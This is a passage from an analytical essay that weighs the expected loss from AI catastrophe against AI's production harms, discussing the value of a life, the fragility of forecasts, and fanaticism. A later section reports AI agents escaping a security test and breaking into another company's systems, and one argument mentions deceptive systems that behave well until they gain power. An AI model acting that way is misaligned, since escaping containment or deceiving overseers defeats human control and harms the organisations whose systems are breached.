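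The last row shows how much a low value per life can change the result. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote about catastrophic risks, priced human extinction at $600 trillion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about colliders, reports that he used $50,000 a life, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At that price, the break-even probability in the US is about 0.2%, and the sceptics should consider production harms at their 2025 level larger than the risk of catastrophe. But US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they regulate air pollution, and there is no good reason to use a two-hundredth of that for a death caused by AI.

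Another difference is that production harms happen every year, whereas a catastrophe happens once or not at all. Comparing the 1% risk for a decade with a single year of production harms would wrongly turn the ratio of 900 into 9,000. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that the $100,000 a person would pay at the US value to avoid a 1% risk of death is more than a year's output per head, about $85,000. These amounts also cover different periods, because the output is for one year and the $100,000 reflects the value of the 40 or so years a person has left.

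People killed in a catastrophe late in the decade would have fewer years left to lose than they do now. Jones allows for this in his model by lowering the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left has only 30 left a decade later. The same adjustment raises the break-even probability to 0.0015%. It is probably too large for a whole population, since children born in the meantime have most of their lives ahead of them. Even if those children aren't counted, much of the loss remains. Shulman and Thornley estimate that people alive in 2025 would account for about 80% of the American life years lost in a 2035 catastrophe.

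Discounting matters more. Shulman and Thornley test their argument with assumptions chosen to work against it: a life worth $7 million, a discount rate of 7% a year, and a benefit that arrives only at the end of the decade. Under these assumptions, the loss if everyone in the US died falls from $3.4 quadrillion to $1.2 quadrillion, and the break-even probability rises to 0.003%. This calculation leaves production harms undiscounted, which makes them look larger by comparison, since a 7% rate would also greatly reduce the carbon price.

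Several of these choices combined can change the result even where one alone doesn't. With the harsh discounting and a tenfold rise in AI's damage, the break-even probability is about 0.03% a decade, nearly twice the sceptics' 0.016%. It also exceeds the 2026 panel's near-term figure for slow progress, if a catastrophe kills only a tenth of the population. For someone who thinks the risk of everyone dying is 1% a decade, the expected harm from catastrophe is still more than 30 times the harm from producing AI.

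## Are the probability estimates too fragile to use?

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are too fragile to justify much trust in a ratio like 900 to 1. When researchers changed the way they asked the public about extinction by AI, the median answer fell from 2%, far above the break-even probability, to 1 in 30 million, far below it. But anyone who concludes that production harms are larger has to be confident that the risk is below about 0.001% a decade, and most reasons to distrust the estimates are also reasons not to be that confident.

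### The argument that nobody can justify a number

The best-known criticism of the estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. People have suggested reference classes for extinction by AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but none of them is much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class, but they claim that extinction by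 AI is much less like any past event than an election or a war is.

Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) derives rough probabilities from a taxonomy of possible outcomes, but somebody still has to judge how likely each branch is.

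That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good track record. But these judgements vary widely. Even after months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to show on a graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show who is right about rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always gives the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. G would give a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. Both are rated by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If F and G forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million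 forecasts to be 95% sure that F scored better than G.

The hundred million figure depends heavily on the setup. F and G answer different questions, so chance affects their scores more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, because G would predict ten events and only about five would happen. A general habit of overestimating rare events is therefore detectable. The reference class is a harder problem, because someone who had done well on a thousand unlikely coups and accidents might still forecast AI badly.

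People who favour high estimates admit some of these problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that takes existential threats seriously, says there is no standard method for calculating their probability. Hinton recently called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

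In 2026 the two critics republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they say that the estimates have become no more rigorous, but that they don't oppose forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of numbers that reasonable people can reject. Ranking two harms restricts nobody, so this objection doesn't apply to it, though the doubts about the numbers do. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records a broader objection, that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. Under that rule, nobody in 1950 could have put a probability on nuclear war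 between two nuclear powers.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who decline to state a probability are relying on one anyway. Hickman points out that the critics recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both positions depend on judgements of likelihood, and without numbers a reader can't tell how small a "negligible" risk is or how large the increase would be.

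Ranking harms by expected loss also implies a probability. Someone who ranks this way and puts production harms first because the risk of catastrophe is too uncertain is treating that risk as lower than about one in 92,000 a decade. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that ranking. If they have a different reason for it, such as a duty to the workers, their choice doesn't imply any probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than an estimate they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They don't specify a period, but if the figure covers the rest of the century, it comes to about 0.002% a decade, nearly twice the break-even probability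 for AI's share of the damage from US data centres.

Risk scientists usually describe estimates like these as subjective probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that a subjective probability states what an assessor believes given their knowledge, and suggests comparing it with coins or dice to make its meaning clear. A 1% estimate means the assessor is as confident of the event as of randomly drawing the only marked ball from a hundred. The estimate may still be inaccurate, even if it is sincere and clear.

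Clear numbers also make mistakes easier to find, as an error in one of Hickman's examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. When the attack happens, the sceptic raises the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. This breaks the rules of probability. The chance of both the attack and the catastrophe was at most one in a million, and dividing that by the 1% chance of the attack gives a new estimate of at most one in 10,000. Nobody could have found the error if she had written only that the sceptic was "unconcerned" and then "quite worried".

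Hickman's evidence that judgement can succeed without a formal model is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put its chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened, when some newspapers were still predicting that it wouldn't. But the forecasters had reports of troop movements and a long history of wars to learn from, and they found out within weeks whether they were right. Hickman shows that ranking by expected loss requires a judgement about the risk of AI catastrophe, but the Ukraine example is little evidence that anyone's judgement of that risk is good.

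### How accurate the forecasters have been

A few months before the 2022 tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The first results support this, since 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on them in September 2025.

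Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

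Narayanan and Kapoor, writing before these results came out, say that anyone who must use the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts usually predict worse. The results weaken that argument, since the superforecasters did not predict better than the domain experts, and on AI they did worse than the group with the higher estimates of risk. But someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

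The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants with better short-run accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because there were only 38 questions and the groups differed little in accuracy. But the results give no basis for trusting either the optimists or the pessimists more.

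Individual participants clearly beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule is no help with extinction, because a forecast that humanity will survive another year is right whenever anyone is around to check it.

### How answers shift with the question

The largest effect of wording appears in the tournament organisers' surveys of the public, which titotal quotes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When the organisers asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median chance of extinction due to AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk as "1 in X". The median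 was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the first answer is about 250 times the break-even probability and the second is about 1/2,400 of it. The public's ranking of the two harms would therefore reverse depending on which survey form they filled in. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Percentages suggest numbers above 1, while the lightning example suggests very small odds. At least one of the medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the surveys don't show which.

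People trying to be modest can also give estimates that are too high. In another of titotal's examples, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes says it would be overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. Geologists put the chance at about 0.007%.

AI researchers know the subject better, but their answers also depend on what they are asked and who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes complaints about the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which invited about 20,000 researchers and got answers from roughly one in seven. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions were asked from the pessimists' perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later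 regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether researchers believe in the risk, and that at least one survey should include the question.

An open question gives a very different impression. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports how 3,718 researchers answered when a team at University College London asked what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4.0% named alignment and control. Few researchers mentioned production harms either. Energy and resources were named by 1.4%, the environment by 1.3%, and training data, a category that includes copyright as well as labelling, by 1.1%.

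The open survey doesn't contradict the median of 5% or 10% in the surveys that asked for a probability. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question measures what people are thinking about, but an expected-loss calculation requires their estimate of how likely the outcome is.

Agreement between forecasters is also weak evidence that an estimate is right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question that AI researchers had been asked. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' answers were probably this close because they were all trained on the same articles quoting 10%.

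### Mean or median

When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the choice of average can matter more than any single forecast. Suppose three forecasters put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%, 34 times as large. Nearly all of the mean comes from the highest forecast, so halving that forecast would nearly halve the mean.

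Someone who thinks the three forecasters are equally likely to be right should calculate expected loss from the mean of their estimates, because a one-in-three chance of a 10% risk is by itself a 3.3% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that common scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to report the mean of her range, when her "true belief" may be closer to the median. They give this as a reason forecasts might be too high, but the mean is the right number for calculating an expected loss.

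Alex Bates disputed the use of a single average in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He took a model that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, gave each step a range of probabilities instead of one figure, and multiplied values drawn from those ranges. Most combinations gave a low risk, but a few gave a very high one. Bates summarised them by the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n estimates. The geometric mean of the three forecasts above is 0.1%, the same as their median.

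Critics replied that a government must usually act before it learns whether it is in one of the dangerous worlds, and that until then the chance it faces is the ordinary mean. I think they are right about expected loss. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining the opinions of people who have seen the same evidence, where an extreme answer is probably a mistake. Even then, one forecaster who answers zero makes the result zero.

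Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make a risk look too small. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance at each of several stages and multiplying them together. The stages were probably not independent, as titotal observes, because whatever got Trump through one also helped him through the next.

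In the example, both averages are well above the break-even probability. The mean would fall below it only if the high estimates got almost no weight. Someone who thinks the risk is either 1% a decade or zero would have to give the 1% estimate less than about a 1 in 900 chance of being right.

### The optimizer's curse

Statistics gives us good reason to distrust the estimate for whichever problem ranks first on a list. Suppose ten problems each kill 100 people a year, and a researcher's estimate for each is equally likely to be 50 or 150. Her estimates are right on average, but if she picks the problem with the highest one, she will almost certainly pick a problem estimated at 150, because the chance that all ten estimates are 50 is 1 in 1,024. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It is worst for the options with the least certain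 estimates, and effective altruists chose AI catastrophe from a long list of problems partly because its estimated loss was so large.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 for correcting such estimates. A person should start from a prior, meaning what they would have believed without the estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. With probabilities written as powers of ten, a simple version is

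adjusted exponent = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = s₀² ÷ (s₀² + s₁²).

Here s₀ is the uncertainty of the prior and s₁ that of the estimate, both in powers of ten. Suppose the prior is one in a million per decade (10⁻⁶), the estimate is 1% (10⁻²), and s₀ is 1, meaning the prior could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the estimate is equally uncertain (s₁ = 1), w is one half and the adjusted probability is 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred (s₁ = 2), w falls to one fifth and the adjusted probability to about 0.0006%, roughly half the break-even probability.

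The 0.0006% figure is below the break-even, but it is the median of a wide and lopsided range. Expected value uses the mean, which is about 0.005%, nearly five times the break-even. A large discount for poor evidence therefore cuts the ratio from 900 to 5 without reversing the ranking. A prior of one in a hundred million would reverse it, but there is no reference class for choosing between that prior and one in a million, just as there was none for choosing the estimate.

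Estimates discounted by judgment are no more stable. One writer multiplied the probabilities of a list of claims and got about 37.5%. He thought this was far too high and discounted it to 3.38% for biases the model had missed. Within a year he had raised his estimate to 17.42% (*My P(doom) is 17.42%*).

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Someone who thinks any single number would be dishonest can use a range instead, which philosophers call an *imprecise probability*. Suppose the probability that everyone dies ranges from 0.016% a decade (the sceptical group's median) to 1% (the base case).

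Under a unanimity rule, one loss ranks above another only if it is larger at every probability in the range. Even the lowest probability in the range, 0.016%, is about 15 times the break-even probability, so catastrophe ranks higher. If the range also includes the lowest sceptic's answer, which was about an eightieth of the break-even probability, neither loss ranks above the other. Production harms would rank higher only if every probability in the range were below the break-even.

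A worst-case rule, which economists call *maxmin expected utility*, evaluates each option using the least favourable probability in the range. If the US government could abolish either a decade of damage from AI's electricity use or a decade's risk of catastrophe, this rule would have it abolish the risk. That would leave $37 billion of damage, whereas abolishing the damage would leave a worst-case expected loss of $34 trillion, the base-case figure. Adding the lowest sceptic's estimate doesn't change the result, because only the highest probability in the range counts.

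Both rules give too much power to people with extreme estimates. A single confident sceptic can block a verdict under the first rule, and a single alarmist can decide it under the second. A third rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, but someone has to choose the weight.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a rule that avoids probabilities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they tell policymakers to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Their examples include research funding, mandatory accident reporting and whistleblower protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly suggests asking which measures work across many plausible conditions when nobody can estimate the probability precisely. This seems sensible for choosing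 policies, but it can't rank the harms of producing AI against the risk of catastrophe.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. The essay compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Until then, 2% was the right figure to use in calculating the expected loss. If a risk is speculative, people have more reason to investigate before they spend heavily, but no reason to count the risk as zero in the meantime.

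Fragility mostly widens the margin of error. The probability estimate would have to be about 900 times too high to reverse the ranking. The public's two answers show that errors that large happen, but they don't show that the lower answer was right.

Reversing the comparison requires a positive argument that the risk is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that firms will give AI systems power over important decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that dangerously misreads its instructions will fail early. I find this a fairly persuasive reason to lower an estimate. But to lower it from 1% to below one in 92,000, we would have to be almost certain that the argument is right, including about deceptive systems that behave well until they have power.

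### What the 2026 incidents can add

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents such incidents as evidence that once-theoretical arguments are coming true, but acknowledges that the incidents have not done significant damage. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf blames the company, saying that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI finds it convenient to attribute intentions to its models.

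The rule used to find the error in Hickman's example also limits how much this evidence can change anyone's estimate. If a person gave an event probability p beforehand, seeing it can multiply their estimate of extinction by at most 1/p. Someone who gave such an incident a 50% chance can at most double their estimate. Someone who gave it a 10% chance can multiply theirs by at most ten, which would raise the sceptics' 0.016% a decade to 0.16%. To reach that limit, they would have to think that every path to extinction includes an incident like this one.

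The real shift should be smaller, because the agents did nothing close to taking over. *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Some specialists are more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

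No before-and-after figures isolate the effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast of four AI models on 10 September was a 0.47% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. In May and June, the institute's human experts had forecast 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. But the forecasters differed as well as the dates, and the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

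If Khlaaf's explanation is correct, the incident is weak evidence about AI systems' goals and better evidence about how carefully a leading company contains them. This is relevant to the argument that firms will test AI systems before trusting them with power, because these agents did their damage during a test.

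## Does the argument rest on tiny probabilities of enormous losses?

The argument rests on tiny probabilities only in the version that counts people who might live in the future. If we count only people now alive, the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the harms of producing AI once the risk is above about one in 92,000 a decade. An American is about 100 times more likely than that to die on the road, and people don't usually consider road safety a bet on remote possibilities. If we also count everyone who might live in the future, the expected loss from catastrophe is greater at almost any probability. Critics are suspicious of both versions, but the second deserves most of that suspicion. In either version, one person can change the risk only slightly, which is a problem even for people who put the total risk at 1%.

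### Counting future generations

The appeal to future generations owes most to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

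A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gave a more cautious figure that leaves out space travel. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives.

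Losses this large outweigh production harms even at tiny probabilities. The worldwide total for production harms, a deliberately high estimate of $710 billion a decade, is equivalent to 71,000 deaths at $10 million each. If a catastrophe would cost 10¹⁶ lives, its expected harm equals that total at a probability of about one in 140 billion per decade. Even the public's lower answer about extinction, 1 in 30 million by 2100, is about 600 times that probability when spread evenly over the decades.

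Bostrom also estimates that a future in which most minds run on computers would contain 10⁵² lives. Allowing only a 1% chance that this is right, he concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. An error that large makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a reason to doubt that better evidence could settle the matter.

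The large numbers apply to both sides of the comparison. Bostrom says that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. The same goes for production harms. Suppose that treating labellers well made them train safety filters more carefully, and that this lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion. At 10¹⁶ lives, that would save 100,000 lives in expectation, which is more than all the direct harm in the generous total. Nobody can estimate effects that small, so nobody can be confident of the ranking on this version of the argument either. Bostrom calls his rule of minimising existential risk a rule of thumb at best, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

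### The mugger and the devil

If the risk is 1%, the argument already works without counting future people, and counting them only strengthens it. Counting them becomes a problem when someone relies on the size of the future to make up for a probability that would otherwise be too low to support the argument.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this problem into a dialogue, using an idea from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses, because he thinks the mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the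 mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

All the quantities in the story are finite, so doubts about infinity don't help Pascal. His earlier reply might help. If he thought a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days was 100 times less credible than a promise of 10 quadrillion, the expected gain would fall to one day, and he would have no reason to pay. But this reply is harder to apply to AI, because Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives come from assumptions about how long the Earth will stay habitable, and a longer future doesn't make an AI catastrophe this century any less likely.

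*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a quiet pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, appealing only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, a one-in-10¹⁵ chance that buying the drink saves humanity would be worth ten lives in expectation.

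*Fanaticism* is the view that a chance of a large enough good is better than any certain good, however tiny the chance. Most people find this absurd, but the alternatives are also hard to accept. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with a story about a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value. But after 50,000 swaps, the man's chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10²¹.

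The same steps work with losses. Suppose that producing AI is certain to kill 1,000 people. A 99.9% chance of 10,000 deaths seems worse than that, and a 99.8% chance of 100,000 deaths seems worse still. If we keep lowering the probability and raising the number of deaths in this way, each step seems worse than the one before, and we eventually reach a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen.

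Anyone who counts only people now alive has to stop after six steps, when the toll is a billion and the probability is still above 99%, because a seventh step would raise the toll above the world's population. The main difference between the two versions of the claim is that only a limit on the possible loss sets a probability below which production harms are larger.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that everyone has to accept one of three uncomfortable views:

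- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness. The final gamble really is better than the certain year of life.
- Timidity. At some step, no increase in the payoff, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity. Each gamble can be better than the one before it although the last is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity but raise several objections to timidity. The usual explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit. If 10¹⁰ years of happy life come close to that limit, a coin toss for either 10¹⁰ years or an hour of misery is better than one for either 10⁸⁰ years or an hour and one second of misery, because the extra second outweighs all the extra years. The importance of helping people here could also depend on how well life went in distant galaxies long ago, since that affects how near the universe already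 is to the limit. With losses, a timid person must think that extra deaths matter less and less as the toll rises, which Beckstead and Thomas consider especially implausible.

But someone who relies on fanaticism to rank AI catastrophe above the labellers' trauma may have to rank something stranger above AI catastrophe. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that fanatics should in practice focus entirely on tiny chances of infinite value, since they can't be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. They would then work on preventing AI catastrophe only if that happened to offer the best of those chances.

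### Defending fanaticism, or ignoring small chances

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion that most people reject. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save someone from malaria and spending it on research that has a minute chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He thinks the research is better, and argues that people shouldn't trust their intuition here because intuition handles small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This evidence also matters for the ordinary version of the claim, because the risk in the base case is 1% a decade. Some of the scorn for that claim may come from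 the same habit of treating a 1% risk as no risk.

Wilkinson also uses a sequence of trades like the devil's, starting with saving one life for certain and moving to saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999. He admits that an opponent could refuse one of the trades. His further arguments are meant to show the consequences of refusing. It would, for instance, make today's choices depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism is awkward, but they are a weak reason to spend money on a chance of one in 140 billion. Someone who finds every available theory implausible can reasonably be unsure which one to follow.

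In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues against the principle that people must always refuse such gambles, but he doesn't think they have to accept them. On his view, a person could spend the $2,000 on either bed nets or the research without making a mistake.

Another philosopher, Bradley Monton, proposes that people ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, which would let them dismiss the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. An AI catastrophe could differ in the system involved, the date and the cause of death, so each detailed scenario has a tiny probability. A person who applies the threshold to each scenario separately would ignore them all, even if together they add up to a 1% risk.

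To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest a revised rule, tail discounting, that groups outcomes by how good or bad they are. A person ignores the very worst outcomes only if their combined probability is below the threshold. This rule would count the 1% risk in full, but it still has an odd effect near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the proposal leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

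Beckstead and Thomas use 0.001% as an illustration of a threshold below which a risk is ignored. Applying it to the risk over a decade would not change the ranking for people now alive, because production harms are already larger when the risk is that low. It would rule out only the version of the argument that relies on future people to make up for a lower probability. But nobody has a good reason to apply the threshold to a decade rather than some other period. If people judged the risk one day at a time, they would ignore even a 1% risk per decade, because it is only about 0.0003% a day.

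Monton also argues for ignoring such long shots because a person has only one life and makes too few decisions for luck to even out. This challenges a common defense of expected value, that it gives the best results over many gambles. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that countless people's choices do add up to a long run. This reply works for separate gambles, such as a thousand charities each funding an unlikely cure. It is less convincing for extinction, because everyone shares a single gamble that can't be repeated if it goes badly.

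### When danger never passes

Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives is based on the assumption that if humanity avoids catastrophe, it will last until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated. He begins with how risk accumulates over time. People who think the present century is dangerous often say nothing about the danger in later ones.

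A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each century has a 20% risk of extinction and 10 billion births. If humanity gets through this century, it will last 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 centuries on average, counting this one. Extinction now would therefore mean 50 billion fewer lives, which is about six times the number of people now alive but a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶.

The value of removing this century's risk comes out the same however large the risk is:

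risk × expected loss = r × (v ÷ r) = v,

where r is the risk per century and v is the value of one century. At 20%, removing the risk saves 0.2 × 50 billion, or 10 billion lives. At 1%, humanity would last 100 centuries on average and extinction would cost a trillion lives, but removing a 1% chance of it again saves 10 billion. If later centuries are better than this one, so that the second is worth twice as much, the third three times, and so on, the value rises to v ÷ r. That is five centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and 100 at 1%, so the more pessimistic person has less reason to reduce the risk.

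The estimate returns to around 10¹⁶ lives only if the risk falls to about one in a million per century and stays there. Some people expect this, perhaps because safe and very capable AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Thorstad's objection doesn't refute them, and they don't have to be confident, since even a 1% chance that humanity becomes permanently safe gives 10¹⁴ expected lives. But the argument then depends on a second uncertain event as well as the catastrophe, and for anyone who thinks permanent safety is very improbable, it again rests on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

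### Leaving future people out

Shulman and Thornley, who counted only American lives in their calculation, argue that governments can justify a large effort without counting future generations. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which agencies already use for pollution, supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes because a catastrophe would kill so many living citizens. If the US government could lower the risk of everyone's death over the next decade from 1% to 0.9%, the benefit at $10 million a life would be $3.4 trillion, about 90 times the damage from AI's electricity use over the same decade. Under the harsh assumptions Shulman and Thornley use as a test, the benefit would still be $1.2 trillion.

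This method also protects against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous number of happy years in return. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for safety, and nobody can pay more than they have, however many years the stranger promises. The possible loss is therefore limited, and it becomes unimportant if its probability is small enough.

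This protection also makes the conclusion more modest. Someone who accepts the lowest sceptic's estimate, a one-in-a-million risk by 2100, can't support the argument with cost-benefit analysis and would have to appeal to future people. People with higher estimates can say that the expected harm from catastrophe is hundreds of times larger than the harm from production, but not that production harms are negligible by comparison. Bostrom reached a similar view in 2003. If only existing people matter, he wrote, extinction would cut six billion lives short by about 40 years each, which is in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but would not dominate everything else, and a person's priorities should depend on where they can do the most good.

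Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people now alive would survive long enough to enjoy the benefits of settling space, possibly for billions of years of experience. If those years keep their full value, the possible losses are astronomical even without counting future people. Counting those years fully also favours faster technological progress, because people who die of old age will miss the benefits. To avoid astronomical numbers, the argument must therefore count only people now alive and also limit how much one life can be worth, as cost-benefit analysis does.

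### One person's share of the risk

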